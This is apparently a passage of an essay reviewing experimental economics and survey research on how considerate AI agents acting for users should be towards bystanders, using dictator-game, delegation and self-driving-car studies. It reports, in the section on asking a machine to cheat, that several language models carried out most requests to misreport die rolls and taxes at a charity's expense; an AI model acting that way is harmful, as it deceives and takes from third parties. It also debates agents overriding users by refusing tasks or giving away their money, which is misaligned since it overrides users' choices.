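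| Population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent had a target of 90°, each agent's goal was for the others to have the apples. Most did the work that kept the apples growing, and a few specialised in eating them. The totals were high but very unequal.

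The researchers conclude that mixed populations do better than uniform ones, because their median rewards were higher in both games (27.8 compared with 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup). But the mixed populations had mean angles from 15° to 75°, while the uniform ones had only 0°, 45° or 90°. At 45°, the only mean they share, both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The good result at 75° may therefore be due to the high average angle as much as to the variety.

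The average human angle on the slider was between 24° and 28° in the two long-term panels. The closest population here, with a mean of 30°, also failed to keep the river clean. A target for the distribution of rewards is a different quantity from a slider score, so a designer can't copy a human angle into a formula just because the formula contains an angle. For the same reason, this failure doesn't show that human levels of concern are too low for a group to cooperate.

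#### Agents that cannot see others' rewards

These agents could read each other's rewards directly, which an agent outside a simulation usually can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this advantage in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns which events earn it rewards, then uses this to estimate how well the others are doing. For instance, an agent that has learned that apples are worth a point counts a point for another agent when it sees that agent eat one.

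In a cleaning game like McKee and colleagues', the most productive group was made up of agents that could see the others' true rewards and gained when the average of those rewards rose. The group earned 1,530 points, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest agent earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that had to estimate the others' rewards produced the most even result. Their group earned about 12% less, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and took about a fifth of the apples.

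The inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating when they could see only part of the map, largely because they misjudged how well off the others would be. Some agents that wanted the others to do well kept cooperating. This fits the earlier point that an agent seeking equality needs to know more about a bystander than an agent maximising a weighted total does.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that valued apples differently, making an apple worth two points to two of the five agents and one point to the rest. The agents that valued them more did not get noticeably more apples under any method, even when the others could see their true rewards.

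### Adding up the weight over many bystanders

Both of these studies average the other agents' rewards, while the formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues sums them. The two methods are equivalent with one other agent, but they can lead to opposite decisions with several.

Another of Mohamed and colleagues' games, Escape Room, shows the difference. Five agents are in a room, and the door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever, which costs each a point. Every agent at the door then earns 10 points. Suppose two agents are pulling, two are at the door, and the fifth has to decide whether to pull. Pulling costs the fifth agent one point and gains the others 20. If it adds up the others' rewards, it pulls when $20w > 1$, or when $w$ is above 0.05. If it averages over the four others, their gain is only 5 points, so it pulls when $w$ is above 0.2.

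A designer can't use the human weights to decide whether an agent should add or average harms across people, because most of the experiments had only one recipient. If an agent applies $w = 0.4$ to each person and adds the results, two bystanders who each lose one unit count for 0.8, and it takes a third, bringing the total to 1.2, to outweigh one unit of task reward. If the agent averages, any number of bystanders who each lose one unit count for 0.4. Either method requires the designer to put task reward and harm on a common scale.

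#### Dictator games with several recipients

Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, tested whether people add or average by having 120 participants divide tokens between themselves and one to nine others. Each token passed paid every recipient, so passing one token to a group of three created three payments. The table shows the average share of tokens passed when a token was worth ten cents to whoever received it.

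| Recipients | Share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 9 | 38% |

People gave more when more people benefited, but not in proportion. A linear chooser who applied a weight of 0.4 to each recipient and added the results would have kept everything when there were one or two recipients and given everything away when there were three or more.

Andreoni describes the value that a giver places on paying $\pi_o$ to each of $n$ people as

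$$g = n^b\,\pi_o$$

The giver cares about the recipients' total when $b = 1$ and only about their average when $b = 0$. The estimate of $b$ for the whole group was 0.68, so giving a dollar to each of two people was worth about as much to the giver as giving $1.59 to one person. Among the 109 participants who were not perfectly selfish, 17% cared only about the total, 25% only about the average, and the rest were in between. With a single recipient, the estimated formula gives a caring weight of 0.42 when the giver and recipient have the same amount.

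The next table applies a weight of 0.4 to different numbers of bystanders who each lose one unit. For simplicity, it treats the agent as a linear chooser.

| Bystanders | Added up ($b = 1$) | Andreoni's estimate ($b = 0.68$) | Averaged ($b = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 16 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

With Andreoni's estimate, it takes four bystanders to outweigh one unit of task reward. The last row goes well beyond the nine recipients in his experiment, and he warns against relying on such extrapolations.

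#### Benefits for one, costs for many

An agent usually helps one principal and may slightly harm many bystanders. In *Us and Them*, Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013) studied a similar situation with 383 students. In one of their games, the decider always got 15 tokens and chose a number $x$ from 0 to 10. A receiver got $5 + x$ tokens, and each "payer" got $15 - x$. There were 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers.

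With one payer, deciders chose 4.98 on average, which left the receiver and the payer with about 10 tokens each. The average fell to about 3.4 with three payers and stayed there with six and forty. With forty payers, deciders took a total of 136 tokens to give the receiver 3.4. They seemed to give forty payers no more weight than three. The same happened in games where the decider also profited.

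In two other games, Kesternich and colleagues kept the total cost constant and spread it over more people. Deciders imposed about 27% more of that cost when six people shared it than when one person paid it all. They may have wanted to protect whoever ended up with the least, since each payer loses less when more people share the cost.

These results differ from Andreoni's, in which the value of a gift keeps growing with the number of recipients, but more and more slowly. The results may differ because Andreoni's participants gave their own money to a group, while participants in the study by Kesternich and colleagues took other people's money to help someone poorer.

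#### Why an agent should probably add

A designer who copied either pattern would get an agent whose decisions depend on how its actions are grouped. Suppose an action earns 8 points for the task and takes one point from each of 40 bystanders. With Andreoni's estimate and $w = 0.4$, the agent counts the harm as 4.9 and goes ahead. If the same work is split into 40 actions, each earning 0.2 points and taking one point from one bystander, the agent counts each harm as 0.4 and refuses them all. The total gain and harm are the same in both cases, so a company could get the agent to accept the harm by bundling the actions. An agent that counts 0.4 for each bystander refuses in both cases.

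*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models traffic at a bottleneck, with each vehicle weighing its own delay against the total extra delay that its choice causes for everyone. Suppose a car can save itself 60 seconds by taking a route that delays each of 100 other drivers by 2 seconds. With a weight of 0.4 on others' delay, it counts the total of 200 seconds as 80 and doesn't take the route. If it used the average delay instead of the total, it would count only 0.8 seconds and take the route.

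Adding up harms across people makes mistakes about small harms more serious. If the car estimates that it will delay each driver by 2 seconds when the correct figure is 1, it gives up the faster route to avoid a total delay it should have counted as only 40 seconds. With one other driver, the same mistake would not have changed the car's choice.

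## What people want from agents that act for them

In most of the experiments so far, the person who chose to be kind also bore the loss, but when an AI agent avoids harming a bystander, the loss usually falls on its principal. A weight estimated from the dictator game measures what people will give up themselves, not what they want an agent to give up on their behalf.

Agency law gives principals some grounds to object to a considerate agent. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent's loyalty partly means that all the benefits of its actions go to the principal. In the paper's example, an agent has to buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers of identical products. If the developer has built in a particular idea of harmlessness that makes the agent pass over the cheaper seller, the developer has interfered with that loyalty.

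If people care only about outcomes, they should want an agent to have the same caring weight as they do, because it would then make the choices they would have made. Experiments on delegation test whether people care only about outcomes.

### Hiring someone to divide the money

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments based on the dictator game. Principals either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided. In many cases they got close to nothing, which implies a weight near 0 under the logarithmic formula.

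Hamman and colleagues suggest that principals may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. Repeated hiring makes this easy because a principal can drop an agent who gives too much, without having to refuse the recipient. The dictators who paid a dollar to quietly leave the game seem to have had a similar motive. A company that kept whichever version of an AI agent its customers preferred could select for a low caring weight in the same way, even if no customer asked for one.

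But delegation doesn't always reduce giving. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let principals choose whether to divide the money themselves or let an agent decide. Principals who divided it themselves gave less than the agents did, probably because people who intend to keep the money have little need for someone else to decide.

Delegation can also disadvantage a person who has a veto. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that proposers in an ultimatum game ended up with a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether or not they had to use one. Responders, who can veto the offer, got less when they used a delegate whose instructions the proposer did not see.

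#### Spending somebody else's money

*Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others* examines choices people made for another person without gaining or losing anything themselves. These choices were mostly indistinguishable from the ones people made for themselves. Where they differed, people were willing to pay more on the other person's behalf, including in donations to charity. The choices were hypothetical, so they may overstate this generosity.

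In Kesternich and colleagues' study, deciders took money from some people to help someone poorer. Their choices show what a third party thinks is fair, but not what the people who paid would have wanted.

*Robbing Peter to pay Paul?* gives more direct evidence of what principals want. In its experiment, agents could move money from the principal to a charity or from the charity to the principal, and principals set profit targets for their agents. A large proportion of principals chose targets that didn't require taking anything from the charity. But agents with these targets could still take the charity's money, and some principals may have chosen them only because they thought agents would ignore higher ones.

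### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would report 35 points on average, and someone who always reported a six would get 60, so cheating could earn about 25 cents extra at the researchers' expense.

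The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

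Participants who wrote explicit rules had to tell the machine to report a two as a six, while those who used the dial could ask for profit without telling it to cheat. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people can avoid stating what they want done.

The difference between the interfaces may partly reflect careless choices. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who picked a setting at random would be honest 14% of the time. Someone who picked at random among the three datasets would be honest 33% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, but careless settings would raise those too. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the difference between personal reports and explicit rules, because writing a dishonest rule takes some thought.

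In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose to report the rolls themselves. Honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in the table. About half delegated regardless of which interface they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. People did not seem to delegate in order to have an excuse for dishonesty, but they used the excuse once they had it.

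#### Human agents refuse more often

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines.

Human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded to these instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating in this experiment and a later one about taxes, even though refusing lost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

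The tax task is more relevant to bystanders because cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Each undeclared dollar moved 35 cents from the Red Cross to the principal, the same one-for-one trade as in the ordinary dictator game. On average, principals wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

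A person who gave the charity's money a constant weight below 1, relative to their own, would declare nothing. When they chose how much to declare, most principals were probably following a rule about honesty or taxes more than weighing the charity's money against their own. If so, an agent that inferred their caring weight from these instructions would overestimate it, and might give away money that they regarded as theirs.

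Human agents also have a conscience, which partly protects bystanders from a selfish principal. Replacing the human with a compliant model removes that protection, even if the instructions stay the same. Köbis and colleagues tried to restore some of it by adding reminders to the models' prompts. The most effective reminder explicitly banned the specific form of cheating and came at the end of the principal's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well.

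When principals could choose agents based on the agents' past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This fits the pattern in Hamman and colleagues' experiments. However, after trying both kinds of agent, 74% of participants in each of the die-roll and tax tasks said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

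*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evidence that delegation can help a group cooperate. In a collective-risk game, players must jointly contribute enough to reach a target or risk losing what they have left. Agents programmed in advance kept contributing where human players might have reacted angrily to what others did. An agent that follows its principal's earlier, calmer instructions can be more cooperative than the principal would have been in the moment. Individual gains were very unequal, though, which may explain why most participants said they would prefer to play themselves.

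### Whether people hold machines to a stricter standard

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's method to compare norms for people and machines. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. For half, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

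The equal split got the highest average rating in both groups. The table shows how much lower or higher the ratings were when a model made the decision, on Krupka and Weber's scale from −1 to 1.

| Amount given to recipient | Change in rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant after correction) |

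Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that the ratings fell more for divisions that favour the dictator than for those that favour the recipient. However, the ratings also fell more for an equal split than for keeping everything, so the advantage of an equal split over keeping everything is about 0.1 points smaller for a model. A dictator who follows Krupka and Weber's formula responds to this difference between ratings, and by their estimate the change would reduce what the dictator would pay to share equally by about 27 cents. The ratings therefore don't show that people want a model to share more than a person would.

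Ratings changed more clearly at the generous end. Relative to an equal split, respondents rated giving everything away 0.27 points higher for a model than for a person, and nearly twice as many gave it their highest rating. They still favour a caring weight of about 1 for a model, but they tolerate higher weights more than they do for a person.

Respondents may also have disliked the delegation itself. A model that split the money equally did what the norm requires, yet its rating fell almost as much as any other model's. If people think that a person should make this decision, no setting of $w$ will remove all of their disapproval.

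In their second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. When the offer came from a human, the ratings did not differ significantly between a model rejecting it and a person rejecting it. A rejection takes away the principal's money as well as the other player's, so people seem to accept that a model may give up some of its principal's money to enforce a norm of fairness. Participants also thought it more acceptable for a person to reject a model's offer than a human's, though mainly when the offer was generous.

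These ratings come from people outside the game, so they are evidence about the public's norm. Users might prefer something else when the model is dividing their own money.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Research on self-driving cars distinguishes more clearly between what users want and what the public wants. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed Americans online about cars that must choose between killing a passenger and killing pedestrians. *Science* published the work the next year as Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016).

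In the first survey, 76% of the 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% of the 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

We can translate these answers into weights. If a car gives each pedestrian's life a weight of $w$ relative to its passenger's and adds them up, it should sacrifice the passenger to save $n$ pedestrians when

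$$nw > 1$$

Approving of the sacrifice for ten pedestrians implies a $w$ above 0.1, and refusing it for one implies a $w$ of at most 1. If we treat the two samples as alike, roughly half of the respondents have a $w$ in that range. This is the weight a designer needs, because it compares a bystander with the agent's principal.

It may be too low, however, because the car has to swerve to save the pedestrian, and many people are reluctant to cause one death to prevent another. In a later survey, an algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save another also got little support, although no passenger was at risk. Some of the 77% who did not approve of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian may have valued both lives equally but felt the same reluctance.

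#### As a judge, a road user and a buyer

The later survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points between several algorithms on each of three questions. Respondents gave the algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for how moral it was, 50 for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and 33 for how likely they were to buy it. Respondents thus wanted a car to put less weight on other people's lives when they would own it than when they were judging its morality or sharing the road with it.

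The difference was larger when respondents imagined a family member in the car with them. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers was 50, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. They still rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma with self-driving cars. Everyone is safer if all cars minimise total deaths, but each owner is safer still if only other people's cars do. People can therefore approve of considerate agents but leave it to others to use them.

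This conflict may be weaker than it first appears. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that the survey results show a slight preference for buying the casualty-minimising car when respondents imagined themselves alone in it. Most car journeys are solo, and sacrificing the passengers of a full car is less likely to save more people than it kills. The surveys were also hypothetical and were carried out in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the attitudes may not last.

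Most AI agents will require much smaller sacrifices from their users than a self-driving car might. Someone who refuses to buy a car that might kill their child may not mind an assistant that uses two minutes of their time to save a stranger an hour. The car surveys show that owners and the public can disagree about how much weight an agent should give other people's interests, but the gap is probably smaller for everyday tasks.

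#### What people would let the government require

If owners won't choose the considerate version, a government could require it. In a survey of 376 people, respondents judged self-sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to make it a legal duty for algorithms than for people. But average support for a legal duty stayed below the midpoint even in the most favourable case, an algorithm saving ten lives, where it was probably between 33 and 46.

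This is the best evidence here that people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. People seem to think the right action is the same for both, but they are more willing to compel a machine to take it.

In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that such a regulation could therefore lead to more deaths, if it delayed the adoption of cars that have fewer accidents overall. Some respondents may have objected to government control in general, so the drop may not be due only to reluctance to be sacrificed.

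### What people ask for unprompted

Surveys about AI models mostly measure what people want as users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted respondents' wishes into categories of values. Truthfulness was the most common, requested by 49%, followed by a category combining helpfulness, friendship and love at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Another category, combining national and family security, was requested by 21%, but only 1% asked for protection of the environment. The most common objection, raised by 18%, was to AI that influences its users' opinions.

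Few of these answers clearly concern strangers whom an agent might harm. People may not care about such strangers, or may not have considered that an AI model could harm anyone but its user. Answers to an open question don't show which explanation is right. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks more directly how much a task affects the wellbeing of people the respondent cares about, but that covers friends and relatives better than strangers.

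Users may not think of an agent's duties in terms of loyalty, either. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), researchers showed a small group a story in which an AI system reveals, after many years, that it has used a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. About half had mixed feelings, six called the behaviour good and six called it bad. Those who objected talked about consent and uncertainty over how the system used the data, and no participant described it as disloyal. If this holds more widely, users might judge an agent that spends some of their money on a bystander by whether they had agreed to the spending.

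A survey could test this by describing an agent that refuses or softens a task to spare a stranger a loss, and varying the size of the loss and how much the user gives up. Respondents would answer as the user, the stranger or an outsider. Telling half of the users about the agent's policy in advance would show whether they object to how much they give up or to not having been asked.

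## Should agents match human altruism, exceed it or follow stated norms?

Users and bystanders want different things from an agent, so a survey of their preferences can't settle how considerate the agent should be, which also depends on moral arguments.

An agent is ordering building materials for its user, and one delivery slot is £10 cheaper than the rest. A lorry delivering then would block a stranger's van, and the stranger would lose £20 of work. An agent that gives the stranger's loss the average dictator-game player's weight of 0.4 counts it as £8 and books the cheap slot, while an agent that gives it a weight of 1 counts the full £20 and refuses to book that slot.

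In the reverse case, no van is in the way, but the driver could also deliver a stranger's parcel, which would cost the user £10 and save the stranger £20. An agent with a weight of 0.4 values the stranger's saving at £8, so it keeps the user's money, while an agent with a weight of 1 values it at the full £20 and pays.

In both cases the agent puts the stranger first when

$$20w > 10$$

so when $w$ is above 0.5. A single weight ties the two decisions together: an agent considerate enough to spare the van driver will also spend its user's money on the parcel. Many people would probably want the agent to spare the van driver, but would be annoyed to find that it had given away £10 without asking.

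An agent can reproduce that judgement by weighting harms at 1.3 and benefits at 0.4. It then counts the lost work as £26 and the cheaper parcel as £8, so it leaves the van alone and keeps the money.

Even two weights on welfare reflect only how much a stranger loses, and ignore whether the stranger had any right to it. Suppose the agent buys the last discounted box of tiles, so the next customer has to pay £20 more. That customer loses as much as the van driver, but few people would say that a shopper wrongs the next customer by getting there first. Nearly everyone would object if the agent used a fault in the shop's website to take tiles that a stranger had already paid for.

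The delivery cases also differ in what the people involved could agree to. The van driver would want at least £20 to put up with the lorry, which is more than the user saves, so the user benefits from the cheap slot only if the driver's agreement isn't required. The parcel's owner would gladly pay the extra £10, so if the agent can contact them, the user doesn't have to pay it.

| Proposal | Save £10, stranger loses £20 | Spend £10, stranger gains £20 |
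|---|---|---|
| Match conduct ($w = 0.4$) | Books the cheap slot | Keeps the money |
| Exceed conduct ($w = 1$) | Refuses the cheap slot | Spends the money |
| Follow the norm for a purchasing agent | Probably refuses the cheap slot | Keeps the money unless the user agrees |

The entries for the norm assume that people expect an artificial buyer to behave as a decent human buyer would. If a designer took the norm from the dictator game, where people rate an equal split highest, the weight would be about 1 and the agent would pay for the parcel.

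### Matching what people do

One reason for agents to match human altruism is predictability, since people already know roughly how considerate others are and plan accordingly. Other drivers often hit self-driving cars that do something unexpected, so a car that drives like a human may be safer than one that is more considerate.

People can learn to predict an agent even if it isn't like them. A purchasing agent that never imposes a loss on others larger than the amount it saves its user would be easier to predict than one that copied human giving, since some players in dictator games give nothing and others give everything. Predictability is a reason to give agents a known rule, but that rule could give any weight to other people's interests.

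A stronger reason is that users may abandon a very considerate agent, so a moderately considerate one can protect strangers better. Suppose 100 users could each save £10 by costing a stranger £30. An agent that gives strangers' losses a weight of 0.4 counts the loss as £12 and refuses, as does an agent with a weight of 1. If all 100 users accept the first agent, strangers lose nothing. If 70 of them find the second too generous in other matters and switch to an agent with a weight of 0, strangers lose £2,100. These numbers are invented, but buyers did say they would avoid cars that might sacrifice them.

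However, this argument may also favor setting $w$ below the human level. Principals in the hiring experiments often ended up with agents that gave close to nothing, so a company that cared only about acceptance might choose a lower $w$ than its customers would show in their own choices.

The remaining argument for matching is that developers should show restraint, because a developer that sets $w$ at 1 applies its own moral view to millions of people who may not share it. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow a ranked set of instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), also included something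 close to matching. In it, the company asked the model to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, including a weak preference for kindness.

However, using a weight of 0.4 is also a moral choice. It avoids imposing the developer's views on the user, but the van driver still loses £20 under a policy they had no part in choosing. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people need to agree on principles collectively so that some don't impose their views on others, and that the people whose lives an AI system affects should widely endorse its principles. Averaging the private choices of dictator-game players does not produce that kind of agreement.

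#### From what people do to what agents should do

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The argument that AI agents should match human altruism needs such an explanation. Players in the dictator game give away 28% of their money on average, but this doesn't show that they should, still less that an agent should give others' interests the weight those gifts imply.

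A defender of matching could add the premise that whatever most people do is at least permissible. This is plausible when people keep most of a small windfall, but much less so when they share a prejudice. If most people in a town ignored harm to a minority, an agent that matched them would give almost no weight to that minority's welfare.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the right goals, raise similar doubts about copying people's choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, the ones people show by their choices, aren't enough. These preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to people's circumstances). A worker who has received little kindness may have learned to show little. The low weight they give to others' interests would then result from how others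 treated them, and would be a strange standard to build into an agent.

The other difficulty is that human altruism has no single measured value to match. In the delivery case, the agent's choice depends on whether $w$ is above 0.5. The mean slider angle converts to 0.54 in the Dutch panel and 0.44 in the American one, so the agent would spare the van driver if its designer used the Dutch data and block the van if they used the American data. Neither conversion is reliable. Choices about pain give weights above 1, and participants in dictator games often take money from the other player when the rules allow it.

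A designer could instead give up on a general weight and copy what people do in each situation, such as when a cheap delivery would block somebody's van. This avoids having to apply a laboratory measurement to everyday situations. But people deciding whether to block a van also consider that its owner might shout at them. An agent trained to imitate their behaviour would copy the effects of embarrassment and fear along with their concern for the owner, and it might stop being considerate when it could tell nobody would find out.

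### Exceeding what people do

The case for a weight above the human one starts with why people may put themselves first. Samuel Scheffler gave one of the best-known answers in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Consequentialism, in its simplest form, requires everyone to do whatever has the best results overall, counting all people equally, which here means $w = 1$. Scheffler thought this ignored the important fact that people care about their own projects and attachments far more than those things matter from an impartial point of view.

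He therefore proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple $M$. The lowest weight on others that this allows is

$$w_{\min} = \frac{1}{M}$$

If $M$ is 2.5, a person may act on a weight as low as 0.4. Scheffler did not put a figure on $M$, so we can't use his theory to judge whether the average dictator gives enough. It does suggest that a weight below 1 isn't necessarily a moral failing, and it allows people to give more than they have to.

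A purchasing agent seems to have no use for permission to favour itself, because it has no rent to pay, no children and no ambitions that £10 would serve. If people may favour themselves only because they have their own lives to lead, an agent with no life of its own should count everybody equally. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its Claude models have some kind of moral status, but this makes little difference to the delivery case, because even if the agent had interests, it would not be spending the £10 on them.

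#### Borrowing the user's prerogative

The obvious reply is that the £10 belongs to the user, who does have a life to lead. If the user may keep it when ordering the materials themselves, it would be odd for them to lose that right by asking an agent to place the order. Someone who relies on an assistant because of a disability would then have less freedom to spend their own money than someone who doesn't need one. On this view, the agent acts on the user's prerogative, just as an accountant may put a client's interests first without having a stake in the client's money.

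An agent can't get a permission from its principal that the principal doesn't have. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative allows too much. If a person may keep £10,000 when giving it up would save a stranger's life, the same multiple would let them kill a stranger to gain £10,000. With an $M$ of 2.5, it would also let the user save £10 by costing the van driver £20, because the user's £10 would count as £25.

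One way to repair the theory is to let people favour themselves only when declining to help. The user may then refuse to pay for a stranger's parcel but may not favour themselves when deciding whether to make the van driver worse off. An agent that adopts this narrower permission behaves as most people would probably want in both cases.

Forbidding every harm would be too strict, though. If the cheap slot saved £1,000, it would be sensible to book it and pay the van driver for the lost work. An agent therefore needs to weigh harms, perhaps with a weight of 1, and should consider compensating people as well as avoiding the harm.

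#### One policy, millions of times

One person who books an inconsiderate delivery costs one van driver £20, but a developer who sets how much weight a widely used agent gives to other people's interests decides every such case at once. A million such bookings would save users £10 million and cost strangers £20 million.

People who use agents are sometimes the strangers affected by other people's agents, which gives them a selfish reason to prefer a higher weight. This would be true in a town where everyone has such an agent and, over a year, is once the user and once the stranger with the van. With a weight of 0.4, each person would gain £10 as the user and lose £20 as the stranger, whereas with a weight of 1 nobody would gain or lose anything. In the parcel case, a weight of 1 would mean that each person spends £10 and receives £20, leaving everyone £10 better off. Everyone would do best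 in both cases if all the agents counted everybody equally, even though each person would prefer their own agent to favour them.

This argument is weaker when people don't take both roles equally often. A company that runs thousands of purchasing agents would repeatedly gain £10 and rarely own the van, while someone who can't afford an agent would only lose. The people who lose most from a low weight may therefore have the least influence over it as customers.

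A higher weight doesn't solve every problem of scale. Suppose thousands of agents check the stock on a small shop's website, each saving its user a few pence, and together they overload it. Each agent may correctly estimate that its own visit makes almost no difference, so the harm counts for almost nothing whether the agent weights it at 0.4 or 1. The developer has to consider the combined effect of all the agents following the same policy. Anthropic similarly says, in discussing honesty, that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

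#### Other people's money, false claims and paternalism

An agent with a weight of 1 is generous with other people's resources, and the problem is bigger than one £10 parcel suggests. With access to its user's bank account, the agent would give money away for as long as some stranger would gain more from a pound than the user would lose. Because there are many poor people in the world, this could go on for a long time. Philosophers often object that strict impartiality demands too much of people, but an agent could meet those demands easily because its user would be paying.

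Other people could also exploit the agent. The van driver might lose only £5 but claim to lose more. An agent that believes the claim gives up the cheap slot when the claimed loss is above $10/w$, which is £25 at a weight of 0.4 but only £10 at a weight of 1. A smaller lie is thus enough to fool a more considerate agent, and a lie that fools one copy may fool them all. A considerate agent therefore needs some way to check what people say.

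Bargaining raises a related problem, although a seller, unlike a bystander, agrees to the sale. An agent that gave everyone a weight of 1 would have no reason to ask for a lower price, because the seller would lose every pound the user saved. Anthropic avoids this by asking Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests.

Finally, an agent that gives on its user's behalf decides how generous the user ought to be. In a passage from its current guidelines, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against this kind of paternalism, where a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, for example that they might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they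 have already made.

The purchasing agent could likewise tell its user that the cheap slot would cost somebody £20 of work. This respects the user's choice and might make them more considerate, since people seem to find it harder to ask for harm in plain words. But it doesn't protect the van driver if the user books the slot anyway. The charge of paternalism is much more convincing when the agent wants to give away something that belongs to the user than when it declines to save the user money at a stranger's expense.

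### Following the norms for a role

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel distinguished several things an agent could follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values. These can lead to different actions in the delivery case. An agent told to find the cheapest delivery blocks the van if it follows the instruction literally. If it follows the user's intention, it has to work out whether they meant "cheapest" or "cheapest without causing trouble". If it follows preferences revealed by past purchases, it may find that the user has never paid extra for anyone's convenience.

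A fourth option is to do what the user would want if they were rational and informed. *Position* (2024), which reviews the goals of alignment, notes that researchers would have to correct the preferences they observe. For example, they would need to decide whether a better-informed user would care more about the van driver or just feel more certain of getting away with it.

According to the same review, Gabriel thinks that values, such as moral beliefs and principles, are the best target at present. That leaves open which values to choose and who should choose them. The second question is crucial for a bystander such as the van driver, who can take part in agreeing on a principle. An agent that follows the user's instructions, intentions or preferences gives the driver a say only if the user happens to care about the driver.

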